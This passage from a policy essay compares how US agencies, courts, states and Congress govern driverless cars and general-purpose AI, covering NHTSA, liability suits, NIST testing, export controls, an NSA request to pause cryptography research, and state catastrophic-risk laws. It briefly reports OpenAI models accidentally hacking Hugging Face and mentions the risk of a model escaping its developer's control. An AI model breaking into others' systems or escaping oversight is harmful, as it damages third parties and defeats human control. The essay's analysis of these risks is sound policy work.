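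The Transportation Department's national strategy, published on 3 September 2026, ties these projects together and replaces the department's policy statements going back to 2016. Fischer, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, describes it as a road map that imposes no new duties. In it, the department promises more rulemaking and new voluntary guidance on subjects such as remote operation and software updates. The strategy does not change the division of authority between NHTSA and the states.

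### California closes the freeways

With no federal standard for driving, states set most of the conditions for putting driverless cars on the road. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. Texas required no permit for driverless cars until a 2025 law introduced one. Washington, DC still requires a driver, though it was considering a permit system in the summer of 2026. California, which has long had one of the strictest systems, requires a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the 2023 accident, long before NHTSA's consent order.

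In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Fortune also reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

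California could impose the freeway ban by restricting Waymo's permit. NHTSA would have had to pursue a recall, because Waymo had never needed a federal exemption that the agency could revise. The state's decision could still be right despite Waymo's better safety record, because a fleet can have few crashes overall and still handle one dangerous situation badly. The decision covered only California's freeways, but Waymo's service then changed everywhere, much as the Illinois law on face scans changed Clearview's business nationwide.

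States can do this because federal law overrides a state's vehicle standard only where NHTSA has a standard on the same aspect of performance. Even a weak federal standard for automated driving would therefore limit what states can require. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA says its research consortium will inform a single national standard and end the "patchwork" of regulation.

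### When can a jury decide?

Under the 1966 statute, meeting a federal standard also does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) explains that most such suits survive because the federal standards are minimums. The Supreme Court's narrow rulings on which suits survive depend on why the Transportation Department wrote a particular rule.

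Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and argued that the car should have had a driver's airbag. The standard at the time let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the justices held by five votes to four that her suit could not go ahead, because the department had deliberately sought a mix of devices, phased in gradually, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have defeated that plan.

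In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the standard again gave manufacturers a choice. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in the middle row of a minivan, and her family argued that the seat should have had a shoulder belt. This time every justice who took part let the suit proceed. Justice Breyer, who wrote the Court's opinions in both cases, reasoned that the department had allowed lap belts mainly to save money and that preserving the choice was not itself a goal.

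A manufacturer can therefore learn whether a federal option protects it from injury suits only by examining the agency's reasons, and perhaps only after a lawsuit. NHTSA now tries to settle this in advance. In its proposal on gear displays, it tentatively concludes that letting manufacturers leave them out would not block any injury suit. The question is harder for the brake proposal, because the family of someone killed by a car without pedals might argue that a passenger should have been able to stop it.

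There is no federal standard for driving software that a jury verdict could conflict with. Voluntary guidance doesn't count as one, and the Supreme Court held in a 2002 case about boat propellers that an agency's decision not to regulate did not block an injury suit. Juries can therefore decide what a reasonable design is before NHTSA does.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*, although the case concerned driver assistance and not a driverless car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should not have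 let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

NHTSA had never required the limit the plaintiffs wanted. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate, had recommended a similar one after an earlier crash. In March 2026 the board went further and recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for Level 2 systems. A verdict this large gives manufacturers a strong reason to add such limits anyway, but it gives engineers little guidance on how to design them. In 2023 a California jury had cleared Autopilot in another fatal crash, and neither verdict specifies which roads to exclude.

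### What the industry and its critics want

The argument for guidance is that the technology changes quickly. A binding test written in 2017 would have suited the cars of 2017, and developers might have designed for the test instead of for safety. Frequent software updates also make a system hard to measure, because its driving record from last year may be a poor guide to the current version. Waymo's record is some evidence that the long absence of federal standards did not prevent a careful company from building safer cars.

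That argument is weaker for careless companies, which can ignore voluntary measures. The Congressional Research Service reports that safety advocates generally want more testing and stricter evaluation, and have opposed exemptions. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for vehicle regulation, insisted that NHTSA's research consortium must not replace binding federal rules.

The industry isn't content with guidance either. In January 2025 Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, argued in *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry needs federal action now. Developers want a higher cap on exemptions and fewer differences between state rules, which voluntary federal guidance can't provide. Some have also complained that crash reporting is burdensome and gives a misleading picture of their cars. Advocates want federal rules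 to set minimum standards for every company, while the industry wants them partly to limit what states can require.

The Transportation Department has asked Congress for more power. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Secretary Sean Duffy sought higher caps, mandatory safety management systems and a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws. NHTSA's lawyers had found a way to revise the terms of an exemption without new legislation, but they could not raise a cap set by Congress by reinterpreting the statute.

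Congress has been considering a driverless-car law for nine years. The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in 2017. It would have raised the cap on vehicles exempt from federal safety standards in stages to 100,000 a year and limited state regulation. A related Senate bill cleared committee but never reached a floor vote, and House members introduced new versions in 2020 and 2021. The 2026 version, introduced in February, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles, let developers remove manual controls and stop states from banning driverless passenger cars.

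House committee members left the SELF DRIVE Act out of the transportation package they approved in May, which covers driverless trucks. The Eno Center thought a separate law on passenger cars was unlikely this session, partly because neither party had settled its position on lost driving jobs or on overriding the states. Like every other unpassed bill, the Act will lapse in early January 2027.

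## Can this approach govern general-purpose AI?

Unlike robotaxis, models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini have no fixed use, while federal agencies mostly divide their work by product or industry. If a company builds a model into a car, NHTSA can order a recall. If it builds the same model into a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration can often require a review before sale. But no agency decides whether the developer may train or release the model itself.

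The gap matters most when a model does damage outside any regulated product. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. The main federal anti-hacking statute punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so it is a poor fit for an accident like this.

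| Federal body | What it can do about a general-purpose model | Kind of power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright Office | Refuse to register material the model generates | A gate, for output only |
| NHTSA | Order a recall if the model drives a car | Enforcement, for vehicles only |
| FTC | Act against a developer that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly | General enforcement |
| Commerce Department | Require a license before foreign nationals use the model | A gate, on national security grounds |
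| NIST, the standards agency | Publish methods and test models that developers hand over | Advice |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Test unreleased models and ask developers to hold back | Advice, with other agencies' powers behind it |

Of the approaches to copyright, privacy and cars, the FTC's approach to privacy carries over best to general-purpose AI. The unfairness test covers practices that are likely to cause substantial injury, so in theory the agency could sue over a dangerously unprotected model before it hurt anyone. But the courts have not settled how much proof the agency would need. In the LabMD case, the FTC had no evidence that the leak of patient data had harmed any patient, and the Eleventh Circuit assumed without deciding that the laboratory's conduct was unfair.

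### Advice and voluntary tests

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organizations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risks, identify them in context, measure them and act on the most serious ones. A 2024 supplement applies the framework to generative AI and lists twelve risks, including invented facts and help with weapons. Neither document sets a safety threshold that a model must meet, so a company can follow both and still release a dangerous model.

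Such documents gain force when others adopt them. A security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine says NIST's voluntary cybersecurity frameworks matter more once auditors, insurers and government buyers expect companies to follow them. State legislators can also give these documents force. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, substantial compliance with the generative AI supplement can help a company defend itself against the state.

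NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers may hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions is more informative because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of doing so. But CAISI can't compel a developer to submit a model or stop it from releasing one that does badly.

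### Orders from the White House

A president can do more than give advice if an older statute grants the power. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make developers report the training and safety testing of their largest models. This requirement was the closest federal equivalent to NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

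Trump's June 2026 order on the most capable models relies on cooperation. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The decision rests partly on a classified test of cyber abilities, so developers can't tell from public information whether their models qualify. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

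The government can also set conditions as a customer. A July 2025 order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That gives developers who want federal contracts a reason to comply, but a developer could sell the government a differently configured version without changing what other customers get. The principles also have little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

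The White House accord of September 2026 includes more commitments but has less legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The following month a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of its leaders is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and other problems. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its 120-day deadline for settling how the government should handle the technology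 falls in mid-February 2027.

### An export license for a chatbot

Ten days after the June order disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department required a license for two of them. On 12 June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It could do this because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. A company that can't tell which users are foreign has to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

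The order also affected a government agency, the NSA, which had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Officials restored access for about 100 organizations late that month, and on 30 June the department withdrew the controls completely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributing the change to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands.

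So the federal government can use export controls to block general-purpose models, and it did so within a day. But export controls work badly as safety regulation. They are meant for threats from abroad, so they don't easily reach a model that an American company trains and uses internally with American staff. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from judicial review under the APA, so a developer has little chance of contesting one in court. Anthropic responded, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process.

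Something similar may happen more often in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but names neither the models nor any source, so it's hard to know how many releases this changed. If the account is right, the June order's promise of voluntary cooperation describes only part of what developers face.

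### The NSA asks for a pause in cryptography research

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the government, and the NSA asked them to pause and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies had not broken encryption, but VandeHei writes that they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

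Accounts of the response differ. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who say OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused. One of them says Anthropic paused in October, and Google's research reportedly stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks. They also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies seem to be objecting politely while cooperating.

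The companies had reasons to cooperate without a legal order. The NSA director decides which models count under the June order, and the Commerce Department had shown that month how quickly it could take a product off the market. They may also have agreed with the request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption is "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds.

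An outsider would struggle to challenge the arrangement. The NSA had issued no rule that a court could review. A cryptographer whose employer stopped a project would have to prove that the agency caused the decision, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* failed to prove a similar claim about deleted social media posts.

The NSA is now considering firmer measures. Geo News describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and to let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances normally come with government contracts, and officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

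Courts have settled little about such restrictions, partly because an earlier dispute ended without a final ruling. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that export rules stopping the mathematician Daniel Bernstein from publishing encryption code violated the First Amendment. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which voided the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its rules before a new decision. The NSA's proposals could bring the question back to court.

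Critics doubt that the pause can work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to do the research that Americans can't: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A short pause could still be worthwhile if it gives people time to replace vulnerable encryption, but that depends on how fast they do it. NIST had already published encryption standards based on different mathematics, and the new weaknesses don't affect them. After the NSA's public warning on 2 December, Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption, and Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish their own in the first half of 2027. Voluntary standards were useful here because companies wanted what the standards offered, whereas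 companies that agree to stop research have to give something up.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California and New York have regulated general-purpose models more directly than Congress has. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

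New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's statute, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them.

Both statutes leave the safety standard mostly to the company. SB 53 requires a developer to explain what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but doesn't define that level or forbid a release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm.

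Trump's order of December 2025 gave the Commerce Department until 11 March to identify "onerous" state AI laws. Under the same order, a January memo from the attorney general, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), created a team to challenge such laws. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the team changes no state law. Someone must first refer a law to the team, the department must sue, and a judge must block the law.

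The first target appears to have been Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Proskauer. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The government argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm. The state's attorney general reportedly agreed to a suspension (FindKnowDo, *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*), and Colorado has since revised the law. The equal protection argument would be little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither is about discrimination. The department would need a different argument, such as that the laws burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak.

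### Companies' own limits

SB 53 builds on a practice that developers began voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. These frameworks can lead a developer to restrict a release when no federal agency could require it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first offer the strongest of those capabilities only to trusted testers.

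But the company that sets a threshold also does much of the testing, decides whether a model has crossed it and can rewrite the document. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose customers to a careless one. But it makes the limits weakest under intense competition, when a rule binding every company would help most. Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for ignoring its published framework, but it can still publish a weaker one if it explains the change.

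### Why the largest risks rarely reach a judge

Courts do hear cases about harm from chatbots, because by then someone has been hurt. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the claim in 2025, citing the context, OpenAI's disclaimers and the lack of evidence that the company knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence claims over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot's output counts as protected speech, and the case won't resolve that question because the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

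Catastrophic risk is hard to govern through court rulings because a person who merely fears an injury usually can't sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups argued that the government would probably intercept their calls. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' fear rested on a chain of possibilities. Someone worried that a future model will escape its developer's control would have to prove a much longer chain. Negligence law also generally compensates harm that has already happened, and outsiders seldom know enough about a developer's internal tests to show that harm is close.

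Companies that face restrictions don't have this problem. xAI could challenge Colorado's law before it took effect because the law threatened its business. Chatbot subscribers have sued over an agreement among developers to slow down, since they can claim they are paying for a worse product. The people a slowdown might protect have no similar claim against a developer that speeds up. Before a disaster, courts will therefore rule mostly on whether precautions are legal, and much less on how careful a developer has to be.

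### Rules before harm or after it

Jamison and Chelle argue for leaving most questions to courts in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They say case-by-case law adapts as the technology changes and avoids writing early guesses into statute, but they concede that litigation is slow and expensive and leaves businesses with a patchwork of precedents. Supporters can add that federal agencies already police fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, and that officials who wrote detailed rules for training models today might well pick the wrong tests. The export order is a good example of this danger, since it cut off the government's own code-breakers along with everyone else.

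AI developers usually know more about the risks than officials do, and this also favors liability. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation in such cases, because the prospect of paying for harm makes people use what they know.

Shavell also explained when liability fails. A company has no reason to guard against damage beyond what it could pay, and a victim who can't trace the harm to its source won't sue. Both problems get worse as the possible damage grows. A lawsuit could compensate the victims of a bad medical answer, but no developer could pay for an engineered pandemic, and if a model escaped human control there might be no working court to order payment. The strongest reason to set some rules in advance is that people can't learn from mistakes they don't survive, but it applies only to harms that nobody could undo or pay for.

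How urgent those rules are depends partly on whether smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe. The Hugging Face hack was a warning to developers and officials that did tolerable harm, and people who trust existing law can reasonably expect more such warnings. Skeptics answer that a model capable of a catastrophe might not fail visibly beforehand, and that no federal rule required anyone to do anything differently after the hack.

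Congress could set advance rules without requiring approval of every model. It could require the incident reports and outside tests that developers now provide voluntarily, and let the government block a release only for a few dangers, with published criteria and a right of appeal. That would be close to the statutory process Anthropic asked for. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models is a step in that direction.

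## Is it faster than legislation?

Agencies and courts often give a first answer long before Congress does, but a binding answer can take them years. A comparison of speed should therefore separate three delays: the time to a first official answer, the time to a binding one, and the time to change that binding answer later.

| Subject | When the question came up | First answer from a federal agency or appeals court | Binding answer | Change since |
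| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI authorship | May 2019, Thaler's application | 2019, the Copyright Office's refusal | March 2025, on works with no human author; none on how much a person must contribute | None |
| AI training | August 2023, the Office's request for comments | May 2025, the Office's report | September 2026, on a search tool; none on generative AI | September 2026, the Justice Department took the opposite view |
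| Consumer privacy | 1998, the FTC's first internet privacy case | The same case | Orders against single companies; no general rule | December 2025, the FTC canceled its year-old order against Rytr |
| Location searches | 2016, Google's first geofence warrant | July 2024, the Fourth Circuit panel in Chatrie's case | June 2026, that police conduct a search; none on what makes a warrant valid | July 2025, Google stopped storing the data |
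| Driverless cars | November 2015, Google's question to NHTSA | February 2016, the chief counsel's letter | June 2021, an order to report crashes; no standard for driving | 2017, new guidance replaced the 2016 policy |

The quickest first answers came from agencies that someone had asked directly. NHTSA replied to Google in about three months, and the Copyright Office refused Thaler's application within a year. No agency is in charge of police searches, so geofence warrants were left to the courts, and the first federal appeals ruling on them came eight years after Google received its first one.

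Binding answers took much longer and covered only part of each subject. Thaler waited almost six years for a ruling that doesn't cover people who work with AI. The brake standard that was an obstacle for Google in 2016 is still in force, and NHTSA didn't propose changing it until June 2026. At the end of 2025, the agency was still planning its proposals on gear displays, wipers, defrosters and headlights, according to NHTSA (2026).

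The length of some of these waits depends on where one starts counting. Judges were already dealing with AI training when the Copyright Office asked for comments, so the wait on that issue was longer than the table suggests. The wait on authorship was shorter in practice because the Office's refusal took effect at once.

Agencies changed their positions the fastest. The driverless-car policy and the Rytr order each lasted about a year, and agencies dropped both after a new president took office.

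Congress is behind in every row because the table includes only subjects on which it has passed no general statute. A fairer test needs cases in which a legislature acted, and a rough estimate of how long agencies take to write binding rules.

### How long a federal rule takes

Since the early 1990s, many law professors have argued that notice-and-comment rulemaking has "ossified". They say courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies take too long to finish rules and turn to guidance instead. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that the evidence was mostly case studies of slow rules and struggling agencies.

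For *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected every notice-and-comment rule that agencies in the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife, proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. They compared the years up to 1975 with the later ones, when the added requirements were expected to cause delay.

The Interior Department's rulemaking did get slower. Of the proposals that became final rules, it finished about 90% within a year in the earlier period and about 65% in the later one, when it took roughly two years to reach 90%. But the department was also issuing over 50% more rules a year, and it still finished nearly 88% of what it proposed, compared with 89% before. Fewer than 1% of its rules took five years or more, and it did not issue noticeably more rules without public comment.

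Some of the extra time probably went into explaining decisions. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun answering public comments. In a 1959 rule, the Interior Department addressed comments in a single sentence and did not mention whether it had received any.

These numbers exclude the time agencies spend on research and drafting before they publish a proposal, and the rules officials never proposed because they expected a fight. The average also hides differences between subjects. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but slightly under 60% of its rules on endangered species. Those rules can need complex scientific evidence and start political fights, and rules on AI would probably have both problems.

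Two more studies found little sign that procedure causes the delay. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, examined all federal agencies since 1983 and found no systematic slowdown. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise*, found that the Environmental Protection Agency generally finished rules in 1.5 to 2 years and that the strictest procedures added little. Johnson warns that the EPA may look quick because it avoids this kind of rulemaking for its most contentious decisions.

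In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the law professor Richard Pierce argues that judicial review has slowed agencies down. He thinks the right comparison is with the years before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed what agencies did. In the 1850s, officials needed only five years to make steamboats less likely to explode. Pierce may be right, but hardly anyone proposes to abolish judicial review, so the comparison is little help in choosing between a rule and a statute now.

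The wait looks longer when counted from the day an agency first lists a planned rule. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors stronger regulation, measured economically significant rules this way, roughly those with an effect of $100 million or more a year. These rules took about 2.5 years on average, and almost four at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Rules that began with an advance notice averaged 4.4 years, twice as long as the others, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* adds that nobody can tell whether the notice causes the delay or agencies use it for their hardest rules.

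NHTSA is planning an advance notice for its standard on how driverless cars drive. At that average pace, the standard, announced in March 2026, would be final around August 2030, about 19 months later than the agency's administrator hopes.

### Statutes that wait for agencies

Congress often passes a statute that orders an agency to write the rules, so people have to wait for both. Two transportation laws, from 2012 and 2015, ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules. By 2022 it had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). GAO's audit *Traffic Safety* (2022) found that the delays ran from about five months to nearly six years, and that the agency had not started on three of the other rules.

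Some causes of delay had little to do with legal procedure. NHTSA had spent more than ten years on a rule on side-impact tests for child car seats, which required a new crash test and a new dummy. A rule on electronic recall notices to car owners slowed down partly because the lawyers were busy with the recall of tens of millions of vehicles with defective Takata airbags. Politics also mattered. Of the 47 rulemakings NHTSA began between fall 2017 and fall 2020, 42 were deregulatory.

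By December 2024 NHTSA had finished 38 of 57 required rulemakings, up from 32 a year earlier (NHTSA, 2024; earlier NHTSA report, 2024). The total of 57 includes rulemakings required by a 2021 law and counts those under older laws more broadly than GAO did, so comparing it with GAO's count of six of 22 overstates the improvement. NHTSA partly credited extra money from the 2021 law for its progress.

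The agency's staff has since fallen 30%, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act now, the remaining staff would have to write the safety regulations it calls for.

How quickly an agency writes a rule depends partly on the wording of the statute. A study of laws that gave the Interior Department new rulemaking powers, summarized in The Regulatory Review, found that the median time to a draft rule was just over a year when the law ordered the department to write one and many years when the law merely allowed it to. Congress can also avoid the wait for an agency by writing the rule into the statute itself.

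### When a legislature moves quickly

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law 11 months after its first version was introduced. Senators introduced that version on 18 June 2024, and the Senate had passed it by early December, according to Tech Policy Press' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024). The House did not pass it before that Congress ended, so supporters had to start again with a new bill. Congress passed the new bill on 28 April 2025, and the president signed it three weeks later. The ban on publishing intimate images took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a way for people to request removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

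Platforms therefore had a binding federal duty 23 months after the bill was introduced. That is faster than any binding answer in the table except the FTC's orders against single companies. Congress wrote the 48-hour deadline into the statute, so the FTC could enforce it without first writing a regulation. A week before the duty took effect, the agency's chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC opened a complaints website the day the duty took effect (FTC, 2026).

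Enforcement may be slower. Experts quoted by CyberScoop (2026) questioned whether the FTC had the resources for it, and the agency does not appear to have announced a case against a platform by early December.

The act is also a favorable example for Congress, because the subject had sympathetic victims, the First Lady's support and almost no opponents. Fake sexual images made with AI had been circulating since about 2017, so counting from when the harm appeared would add roughly seven years. The act still shows that Congress can write a workable rule on AI in under a year when its members agree. Disputes over the most capable models or over state laws are unlikely to go as smoothly.

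The European Union's AI Act, a general statute with stricter duties for riskier uses, took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The member governments settled their position in December 2022 and reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

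The EU AI Act's duties take effect in stages. Bans on certain uses applied from February 2025 and duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, but enforcement of both began only in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to begin that month, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties for this last group will begin more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act.

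So a legislature can be slow even after it passes a law, but the EU amended the AI Act quickly. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 and that it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The process took eight months, less than the year the Rytr order lasted. Postponing a duty is easier to agree on than creating one, but the same amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

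Europe's timetable is weak evidence about what Congress could do, because a single senator can't hold up an EU law. It does suggest that a comprehensive statute takes roughly three years to pass and several more to apply in full. The American approach has had longer than that to regulate driverless cars and has not produced a driving standard.

### Does a quick answer take the pressure off?

A quick provisional answer can delay a lasting one by making it seem less urgent. The Interior Department may have counted on this in 1971. The APA exempts rules about public property from notice and comment, and in 1970 a congressional commission recommended ending Interior's exemption for public land. The next year the department announced that it would voluntarily invite comments. Yackee and Yackee think this looks like an attempt to head off the statute, and the APA still contains the exemption. This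 sequence is good evidence of a motive, though Congress might have left the exemption alone anyway.

The Copyright Office's work on authorship fits the same pattern. The Office advised Congress against a new law, and most applicants who follow its guidance have little reason to lobby for one. Only a few people, such as Jason Allen, have reason to. But most of the public comments had agreed with the Office, so there may have been little pressure for a law to begin with.

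Early agency work can also speed up a lasting rule. NHTSA began a rule on seat belts in long-distance buses in 2009 and published a proposal a year later. Congress still ordered a rule in the 2012 law. By then, according to GAO, the agency had done most of the research. It finished the rule in November 2013, missing its deadline by less than any of the others it missed. TikTok is a different kind of counterexample, because Congress passed a statute after the government's talks with the company failed.

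Agency guidance or a narrow court ruling probably weakens the case for a statute most when it satisfies the groups with the money and organization to lobby for one. Federal guidance on driverless cars, for example, has been in place since 2016, but companies and safety groups both still want legislation because neither got what it needed.

People who remain dissatisfied have few ways to hurry an agency. Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* notes that the APA requires agencies to act "within a reasonable time", which leaves a lot of room for argument. Congress can set a firm deadline instead. NHTSA missed its deadlines, but they gave Congress something to measure the agency against, which led to GAO's audit. The Copyright Office's promised guidance on disclaimers and NHTSA's standard for driving have no such deadline.

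## Is it legitimate?

A rule can arrive quickly and still come from someone who had no right to make it. Four tests help to judge whether people have good reason to accept a decision:

- authority: did Congress or the Constitution give this body the power to decide?
- participation: who could speak before the decision?
- reasons and review: does the body explain itself, and can someone it affects challenge the result?
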